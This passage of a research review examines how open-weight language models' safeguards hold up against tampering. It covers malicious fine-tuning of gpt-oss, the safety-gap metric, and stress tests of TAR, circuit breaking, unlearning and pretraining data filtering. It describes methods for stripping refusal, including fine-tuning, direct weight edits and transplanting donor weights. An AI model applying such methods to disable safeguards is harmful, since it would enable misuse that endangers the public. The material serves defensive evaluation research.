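In biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and web searching. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the modified model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. But it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training data targeted that weakness.

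Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold for biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average.

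Marginal risk depends more on the comparison with other open models. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, but often by a small margin. On the SecureBio tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not put the other open models through the same malicious training, so the worst-case capabilities of those models were probably closer to those of gpt-oss, or even higher. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

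The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system or cracks a code to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

The original gpt-oss never refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusal couldn't have improved its results. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, but its results did not improve. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with cybersecurity, namely poor time management, trouble using its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. A small transplant from a model specialised in cybersecurity would probably not have fixed these either.

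The study may not have found the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that further pretraining might have added knowledge. They did not try merging or transplantation, and no test in 2025 could have covered donor models released later.

The reassuring comparisons in Wallace and colleagues' study are also out of date. In 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was clearly below the High threshold for cybersecurity. The researchers themselves warned that a series of releases could greatly raise the overall danger even if each added only a little to the one before. A developer that compares its model only with the latest open rival would miss this cumulative increase.

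### Measuring what refusal holds back

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to express the effect of removing safeguards as a single number. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. For each model they calculated:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

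Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The questions are harmless in themselves. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the capability score after removing the safeguards minus the score before.

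Suppose a developer trains a model not to give chess advice. The model gets 80% of multiple-choice chess questions right but answers only 5% of requests for advice, so its score is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. After someone removes the restriction, it answers 95% of requests and scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The safety gap is the difference, 0.72, although the model has learned nothing new about chess.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Nearly all the original models had danger scores below 0.05 whatever their size, but scores for the versions without safeguards rose with size, so the gap widened. A developer who tested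 only the original models would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random and complied with every request would score 0.25. Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model is as accurate when it answers harmful requests as it is on a harmless multiple-choice test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score overstates the danger if models do worse on harmful requests. Some overstatement seems likely, because writing a correct plan is usually harder than recognising a correct statement.

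The study compared two ways of removing safeguards. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly, without training, left the quality almost unchanged. This suggests that directly editing out refusal can be both cheaper and less damaging than fine-tuning, at least for models with ordinary safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models with safeguards built to resist tampering, and they could not apply the direct edit to the largest Llama model on their computers.

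Few developers appeared to be running tests like OpenAI's at the time. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models after removing the safeguards.

### When a donor is unnecessary

Whether an attacker needs a donor model depends on what knowledge the target model already contains. The Llama models kept their knowledge of biology through safety training, and gpt-oss could answer the questions about biological threats once it stopped refusing. In both cases the attacker only has to remove refusal, and the direct edit does that using just the model itself. Copying in weights from a donor would add work and could damage the target model.

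In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, gpt-oss complied with requests but lacked the skill to carry them out, so an attacker would have had to add that skill. In 2025, the attacker might have looked for a donor model. By autumn 2026, they could download GLM-5.3, which can already build working attacks. A transplant would make sense only for someone who needed that skill closely combined with another that GLM-5.3 lacked.

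Surgery that adds a skill is therefore unattractive at present, mainly because easier methods work. That could change if developers made refusal much harder to remove or left the dangerous knowledge out of their models.

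## Stress tests of tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Dombrowski and colleagues showed how easily someone can edit ordinary refusal training out of a model, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive changes to the model's weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to keep a safeguard working after someone alters the model. Unlearning tries to remove the harmful skill itself, so that it isn't available even if someone removes refusal. Both methods looked promising in their inventors' early tests but did much worse when other people tested them. Hardly any of those tests involved merging or transplantation.

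### How TAR trains against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of tamper-resistant training, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until the attacks stop working.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can't play chess and that nobody can easily teach to play. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, which doesn't yet need to resist tampering. TAR then repeats the following cycle, 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge:

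1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on chess for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how much chess the attacked copy has regained.
3. Calculate which change to the weights would have left the copy with less chess.
4. Calculate which change would preserve the original model's other abilities.
5. Apply both changes to the original model and discard the copy. Steps 2 to 5 make up the outer loop.

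The whole procedure looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over different attacks. L_TR is a loss that is high when the attacked copy has recovered the skill. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on ordinary text, plus the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the cycles began. The two λs set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping the model useful.

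Step 3 is hard to do exactly because the copy's final weights depend on the original weights through 64 rounds of training. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50, the simulated attack raises it to 0.80, and a slightly lower value after the attack would reduce the copy's chess ability. TAR lowers the original weight, say to 0.45, assuming the same attack would then end at 0.75. A real attack that starts from 0.45 may take a different path, so the method offers no guarantee even against attacks like the simulated ones.

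The choice of L_TR strongly affects how long resistance lasts. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to maximise the attacker's training loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens when it reads text on the removed subject. With this loss, resistance eventually lasted through all the simulated steps.

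Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology. The table compares it with RMU, an established unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on text about the chosen subject. It shows the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly, so guessing would score about 25.

| Model | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attacks | Hazardous biology, average after attacks |
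|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

This result stood out in 2024 because RMU lost nearly all its effect under attack, while TAR kept average accuracy close to guessing. TAR did the same for chemistry and cybersecurity, but general-knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 points. The version of TAR that protects refusal was less effective: after fine-tuning attacks, it complied with 63.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

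Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claims to fine-tuning by an attacker who uses far less computing power than pretraining requires. They didn't consider an attacker who copies weights from another model.

### Circuit breaking

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) took a different approach and interrupted harmful answers while the model was producing them. They reasoned that a harmful request can be phrased in countless ways, but that the model must pass through similar internal states to answer any version of it.

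The training uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary texts. On the harmful set, it compares the model's activations with those of an untouched copy and penalises any similarity in direction:

L = max(0, cos(r_original, r_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore turns the activations away from the direction that supported the harmful answer, and the model's output breaks down. A second loss keeps activations on ordinary text unchanged.

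Circuit breaking cut the average success rate of attacks on a Llama 3 model from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversational ability. These attacks used prompts or manipulated internal states, and none fine-tuned the model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), a stronger attack on the internal representation of the input, also without fine-tuning, succeeded every time, although Schwinn cautions that such attacks may not match realistic threats. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the circuit-breaking model complied with 84.8% of jailbreaks after fine-tuning, more than the model with ordinary refusal training.

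### Repeating the original tests

TAR's good results depended partly on chance. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model five times each, varying only the randomness in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks recovered nothing and that the third brought accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run reached above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can repeat an attack until it works.

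The original set of attacks was also less varied than its size suggests. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks for biology, but 20 of them applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same dataset with different settings. That version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version, which cites their critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

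A more basic problem is that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's model on harmless biology text that it was meant to retain, and it regained most of its accuracy on hazardous questions. They argue that if training had removed the knowledge, data that lacks it could not restore it. The text may have refreshed some useful background, but it can hardly have taught the model most of what it had supposedly lost.

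The safeguard in an earlier public version of TAR's biology model failed even without fine-tuning. The model scored at chance on the standard test, but above 45% when the questions came in an ordinary chat format and people read its full answers. The next version fixed this but was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues attributed some of the remaining resistance to instability during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned TAR's model, the first few steps caused a huge jump in loss, which they suspect damaged the model. This resembles the short-lived resistance that Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid. Such protection can disappear when someone fine-tunes the model more carefully.

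### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presented at the KDD conference, is the broadest comparison of defences so far. It tests each of 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth manipulates its internal states while it runs.

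For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations. It kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Without this limit, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% under the attack that made it look most harmful.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how willing, specific and convincing an answer is. Every model, including the five defended ones, had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test, the same kind of attack produced a score of 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger size did not make the model more resistant.

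TAR had the clearest effect of the five defences, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR-defended model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A user who wanted a capable model, for good or bad purposes, would have little reason to choose this one.

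Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, including TAR, to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but malicious attacks still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70. Four others changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on the two post-trained models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

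These results concern refusal and provide little evidence about whether a developer can remove knowledge. The score also doesn't measure whether the advice in an answer would work, so a small model with little hazardous knowledge can still score highly. None of the defences reliably kept a model refusing after tampering, and this is the finding that carries over to larger and more dangerous models.

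### Tampering without training

TAR prepares a model for attackers who fine-tune it, but it may not stop other kinds of attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a second defence, SEAM, against two known methods that involve no training. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire by arranging the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points against the gradient for ordinary ones. Learning to give harmful answers then damages the model's ability to give ordinary ones.

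Kuo and colleagues report that success rates against the defended models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The two defences, SEAM and TAR, differed greatly. On one benchmark, the rate for the most effective single method rose from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR.

The headline range needs some qualification. On another benchmark, TAR's model answered 29% of harmful requests before any attack, so the starting rate was not always below 10%. The paper also gives two figures, 33% and 77%, for what appears to be the same attack on TAR in that benchmark. Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of many modified versions of the model answered it. On the first benchmark, a single version chosen in advance answered 58% of requests with SEAM but only 6% with TAR, barely more than before the attack.

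Training against one of these methods helped only partly. When Kuo and colleagues added this training to TAR on a small model, the method's success rate fell from 76% to 55%. Without TAR, the same training raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) reports the same weakness in three open-weight models, including one with safety-focused pretraining and another with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful responses increased substantially in tests that required no training. The paper recommends that developers test a model's resistance at the level of prompts, internal states and weights before release, since resistance at one level doesn't ensure resistance at another.

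### Merging is missing from the tests

None of TamperBench's nine attacks merges models or transplants weights, and safety benchmarks that include such attacks are hard to find. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tested eleven models but used only fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) includes four merging methods among its attacks, but it tests fingerprints, hidden marks that help an owner recognise a stolen model. Casper and colleagues list merging among the changes known to weaken safety and note that researchers have not yet studied it as an attack on tamper-resistant models.

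TamperTest is still useful for judging what TAR's resistance is worth. It checks a model at intervals during an attack and multiplies two scores:

tamper resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability is its average accuracy on general tests. The final score is the area under this curve. TAR had the lowest score, which the paper reports as both 0.145 and 0.161. A small Microsoft model with no special defence had the highest, 0.358.

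TAR scored 0.917 on safety and 0.144 on capability. This safety score implies that the model answered only about 8% of four-option questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give valid answers, so much of its apparent safety may have been the result of damage to the model.

A transplant would test these defences in a new way. Under TAR's definition, any change to the weights is a shift from θ to θ + δ, but the training covers only the shifts that short fine-tuning runs produce. A transplant could make a much larger shift in a different direction. TAR might happen to resist it, since the donor's weights may not work with weights that TAR has altered, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

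Adding protection late also leaves behind an unprotected predecessor, which is an ideal donor. Anyone can download the predecessor of TAR's Llama 3 model, so an attacker could ignore the protected version. A developer who relied on a late safeguard would have to keep every earlier version private.

### Reflection AI's attempt to remove a skill

If refusal is so fragile, a developer might prefer to delete the dangerous skill instead. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the company Reflection AI, tested whether existing methods can do this. They used models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, mainly geography, film directors and Perl programming.

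They required an edited model θ to meet two conditions:

loss of other abilities ≤ ε

M_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ for every attack a and every question format f

M_f is the model's score on the removed skill in test format f, and ε and τ are small limits. The second condition is hard to meet because a single attack or way of asking is enough to break it. None of the tested methods met both conditions and withstood attack.

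Proud and Fram showed that models could recognise facts they would not state. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse geography questions, and to give a wrong place name if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A weaker model then proposed possible answers, and the two copies judged each one yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, they picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

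That figure makes the leak look more useful than it was. Over all 159 facts, the defended models found the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the weaker model's own most common answer was right 85.2% of the time, so someone looking for the facts could have asked the weaker model. The experiment still shows that a model's refusal to state a fact is poor evidence that the model has forgotten it.

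RMU, which is meant to suppress knowledge rather than train refusal, left a similar gap. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the right completion first only 47% to 60% of the time, but they still identified the right answer for every fact tested when asked yes-or-no questions. All 24 versions of the edit also damaged other abilities beyond the limit.

The film-director experiments tested a defence meant to mislead anyone trying to edit out refusal. Five of the twelve models that Proud and Fram made with this defence passed the initial checks, and an attack then removed refusal from all five. Afterwards the models could name at most 46% of directors unaided, but ranked the right one first among four candidates at least 94% of the time. Proud and Fram had kept only attacks that left recognition high, so the experiment can't show how often recognition survives such attacks in general.

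Proud and Fram ran the reverse of Kuo and colleagues' experiment and also found that preparing a model for one kind of tampering did not protect it from another. Training against direct edits to refusal preserved 89% to nearly 100% of refusals under such edits, while ordinary refusal training preserved none. But fine-tuning removed refusal from all six models, three trained each way, even at the smallest amount of fine-tuning measured.

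Skills behaved differently from facts. Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl programming from the same Qwen model while keeping Python and Bash. They ran every program the model wrote, so code that only looked like Perl didn't count. When they edited all 36 layers, Perl performance declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at a chosen point. In a separate set of five runs, three damaged Bash too much before Perl had declined far enough. Adding Bash to the material the model was meant to retain didn't help. All five new runs damaged Bash first.

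Editing a single layer did less damage, and all five runs reached the target without exceeding the damage limits. However, the target was only to remove about half of the model's ability to write working Perl. Fine-tuning on 8 examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Eight examples could not have taught a programming language from scratch, so most of the skill must have remained in the model. This result covers only the gentler edits. A deeper removal might be harder to reverse, but the deeper edits tended to damage other languages.

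Small edits can also disappear when a developer saves the model in a coarser number format. Training often uses 32-bit numbers, while developers usually release weights in 16-bit. In the format that Proud and Fram tested, the available values near 0.0123 are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. In two early Perl runs, the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models in training. A developer who tested only the model in training would overestimate the safeguard's effect.

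Rounding can weaken attacks in the same way. The gentlest attempts to restore Perl lost about 82% of their gain to rounding in the 16-bit format, but stronger ones kept nearly all of it, so rounding isn't a defence.

### Looking for the weights behind a fact

These edits damaged other skills because they changed weights that several skills share. Proud and Fram therefore tried four methods that locate the weights or features behind a piece of knowledge and then edit only those.

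The first method split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into components and looked for ones whose removal would delete a single fact. It failed for all 34 facts. Weak edits left the fact in place, stronger ones damaged other knowledge, and the method sometimes picked the same components for different facts. The second method reduced a larger model's accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage neighbouring facts. Untargeted unlearning lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects at that level of removal.

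A third method edited internal features linked to Harry Potter and Ireland. The edited models resisted recovery better than models trained with ordinary unlearning, but so did several models in which randomly chosen features were edited. The benefit may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from finding the right features.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to transplantation. A language model first looks up each token in a table, which has one row of numbers per token. Proud and Fram reset 140 rows for tokens that name particular entities, and the model's recall of related facts fell to 6%. They then used about 42,000 unaffected tokens to work out how to translate between the coordinates of this model and a donor, and copied in the donor's matching rows. Recall rose to 82% with one donor and to 77% with another that had the same design but came from an independent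 training run.

The translation worked much less well when it could only rotate the coordinates and scale them uniformly, restoring recall to 41% and 29%. THESEUS, the alignment method from the theory section, allows only rotations and reflections. That restriction was less necessary here because there were so many matching tokens to learn from.

The donor rows also supplied knowledge themselves. They raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model whose training data had been filtered to exclude the entities. The studies of refusal lacked a recipient that doesn't know something before a transplant and can use it afterwards, and this result comes close to providing one. But it is a very simple case, because the model was tiny, the knowledge consisted of isolated facts, and each entity had its own token. Only 1 of the 307 names that Proud and Fram checked had its own token in the Qwen 3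 models, and a skill such as writing Perl has no single row to copy.

### Does failed localization also hinder extraction?

If developers can't find the weights behind a skill to delete them, an attacker may not be able to find them to copy them, since both would rely on the same tools. A model's skill in Perl also shares weights with its skills in Python and Bash, which would make it hard to copy Perl in a small transplant.

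But deleting a skill has to meet a much stricter standard than copying it. A deletion fails if any attack or question format brings the skill back, while an extraction needs to work only once. If a network stores a skill in two places, a developer has to find both, but an attacker needs only one. Tang and colleagues' finding that many damaged versions of an update still work suggests that this kind of redundancy is common. Side effects also matter less to the attacker, who can copy some Python along with Perl, whereas a developer who removes Perl must preserve Python.

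An attacker can also skip the search by moving whole layers or a complete task vector. Most of the successful transfers between closely related models worked this way. Proud and Fram's transplant restored most of the missing facts, but they could not tell how much of the knowledge had been in the rows and how much deeper in the network.

Failed localization therefore makes small, precise transplants harder but does little to prevent large ones between closely related models. It would be unwise to count it as a safeguard. The evidence comes from four methods, applied mostly to facts in models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and better methods may appear.

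Better methods for locating skills in a model would help both attackers and defenders. Proud and Fram suggest training future models so that dangerous subjects go into a separate set of weights, which the developer can delete before release. If a version that still had those weights became public, attackers could easily transplant them into another model. Like filtering, this approach has the developer act during pretraining, which is a different problem from editing a finished model.

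### Raising the cost

Defenders of this research can reply that a safeguard only has to make tampering burdensome enough, which Casper and colleagues consider the practical aim. Qi and colleagues, whose tests weakened confidence in TAR, agree that such defences may still make tampering harder in some cases. They compare the defences to safes. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes, but buyers find it useful because they know what it means.

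TamperBench provides some support for this reply. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. One defence, Booster, lowered harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The other, a version of TAR, lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above with either defence. Existing methods might therefore help someone who weakens a model's safety by accident, or discourage an attacker who gives up quickly.

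It is less clear that these methods would hinder a more determined attacker. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, while independent testers find that the best methods last only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data could be harder to obtain than computing power, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier that is.

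Only one person also needs to pay the cost of removing a safeguard. They can then upload the modified model for everyone else to download for free. People do this readily, as the thousands of modified models on Hugging Face show. Raising the cost therefore protects best when so few people can afford it that none of them shares the result, or when a hosting site quickly removes the modified copies.

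The usual measure of an attacker's effort may be the wrong one for transfers between models. Breaking a defence that survives a thousand steps of fine-tuning takes computing time and data, but someone with a compatible donor may need neither. They would mainly have to find the donor and get the combined model working, and none of the benchmarks measures how much harder a defence makes those tasks.

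## Training experiments that keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Unlearning tends to fail because most of the targeted knowledge remains in the model's weights. If a developer removes the relevant text before pretraining, the model may never learn the material. Restoring the knowledge has proved harder in models trained this way than in unlearned ones, but someone with the right data can still do it with little compute.

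### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. This check takes almost no compute. The second stage sends the remaining documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the target subject. If the subject were chess, the keyword check would flag an article about medieval bishops and knights, but the classifier should recognise that the article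 isn't about chess and keep it.

Building and running both filtering stages would add 0.83% to the computing needed for training. However, neither of the two main filtered models used the classifier throughout. The "strong filter" model was trained without any document that failed the keyword check, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The "weak filter" model used the classifier only in the final stage. On labelled test documents, the keyword check caught 98% of the target material, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The results therefore come mostly from a crude filter that also removes a lot of ordinary biology.

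Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. All the models were weaker than other open models of their size, so these tests might miss side effects that would appear in a more capable model.

### How much the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they set aside 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

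| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Guessable from the options | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Remaining 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models 9 to 10, so filtering removed only about half of the margin. But the filtered models fell to roughly chance in a harder format, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. Their remaining margin on multiple choice may come from test-taking skill, or from biology learned from documents that passed the filter.

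### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful text, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. The encyclopedia result is better evidence that the knowledge was missing, because training on unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge but can't add knowledge the model never had.

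In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. That figure includes writing the questions, so the training text alone cost less, but dangerous material could be harder to obtain than WMDP's substitutes for it.

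In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences with up to 3 billion parameters and left out viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Such specialised models are harder to protect by filtering than chatbots are, because the missing data may already exist as an organised collection.

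*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic challenge, arguing that a model's lack of knowledge can't by itself guarantee that it will learn slowly. The simplest example in the paper is a model with one weight, *a*, which answers *ax* when given *x*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is *x* itself. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, it always answers 0, which gives no information about the right answer. Its loss is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a gradient of −1 at *a* = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and the model then always answers correctly.

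Rosati and colleagues also tested O'Brien and colleagues' published models. Before briefly fine-tuning the filtered model, they altered its weights in a way that took little compute and changed how it learned but not its initial answers. The altered model reached 69.3% on its training questions, compared with 58.5% for the unaltered filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered one. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the unaltered filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

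That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They compared a filtered model altered to learn faster with an unaltered, unfiltered model, which might also have learned faster after a suitable change. On questions held back from training, the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, but three runs of each are too few to tell whether the gap is real. The attack also lasted 293 steps, not 10,000. Still, it shows that the number of steps a model withstands depends partly on how its weights are arranged, so developers can't use that number to measure how much knowledge is missing.

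### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped them from using it, and also made them more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their internal states. But no combination of defences held when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

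O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. This is less reassuring if the model is capable enough to explain and apply what it finds. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences, although it ranks filtering among the most durable available.

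The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. The company filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

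However, halving a dataset does not remove a subject from it. A model that reads one of two chess textbooks will still learn how the pieces move. The comparison also involved two separately developed models, so it could not isolate the effect of the cut. The partial reduction achieved little here, which is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' results from a much stricter filter. Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open models, but notes that developers have not published details of their methods or how well they work.

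The effect of filtering depends on which subject is removed as well as how strict the filter is. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire scientific or engineering domain can create a durable safeguard, while removing text related to toxicity, refusal or a narrow scientific topic does not. Two of them led the Deep Ignorance work, but they also draw on other groups' studies, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

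O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove most sources of technical knowledge because this knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. Rudeness and compliance, by their account, don't require such facts, and a model can learn them from almost any large body of text. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training. Offensive cybersecurity is a difficult intermediate case because it is technical knowledge that overlaps heavily with defence, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

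### Finer filters and active suppression

Filters can be more precise if they remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the largest models, an unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to match the performance on medical text of a model trained with this filter, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering.

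The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with the strictest token filter refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

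| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
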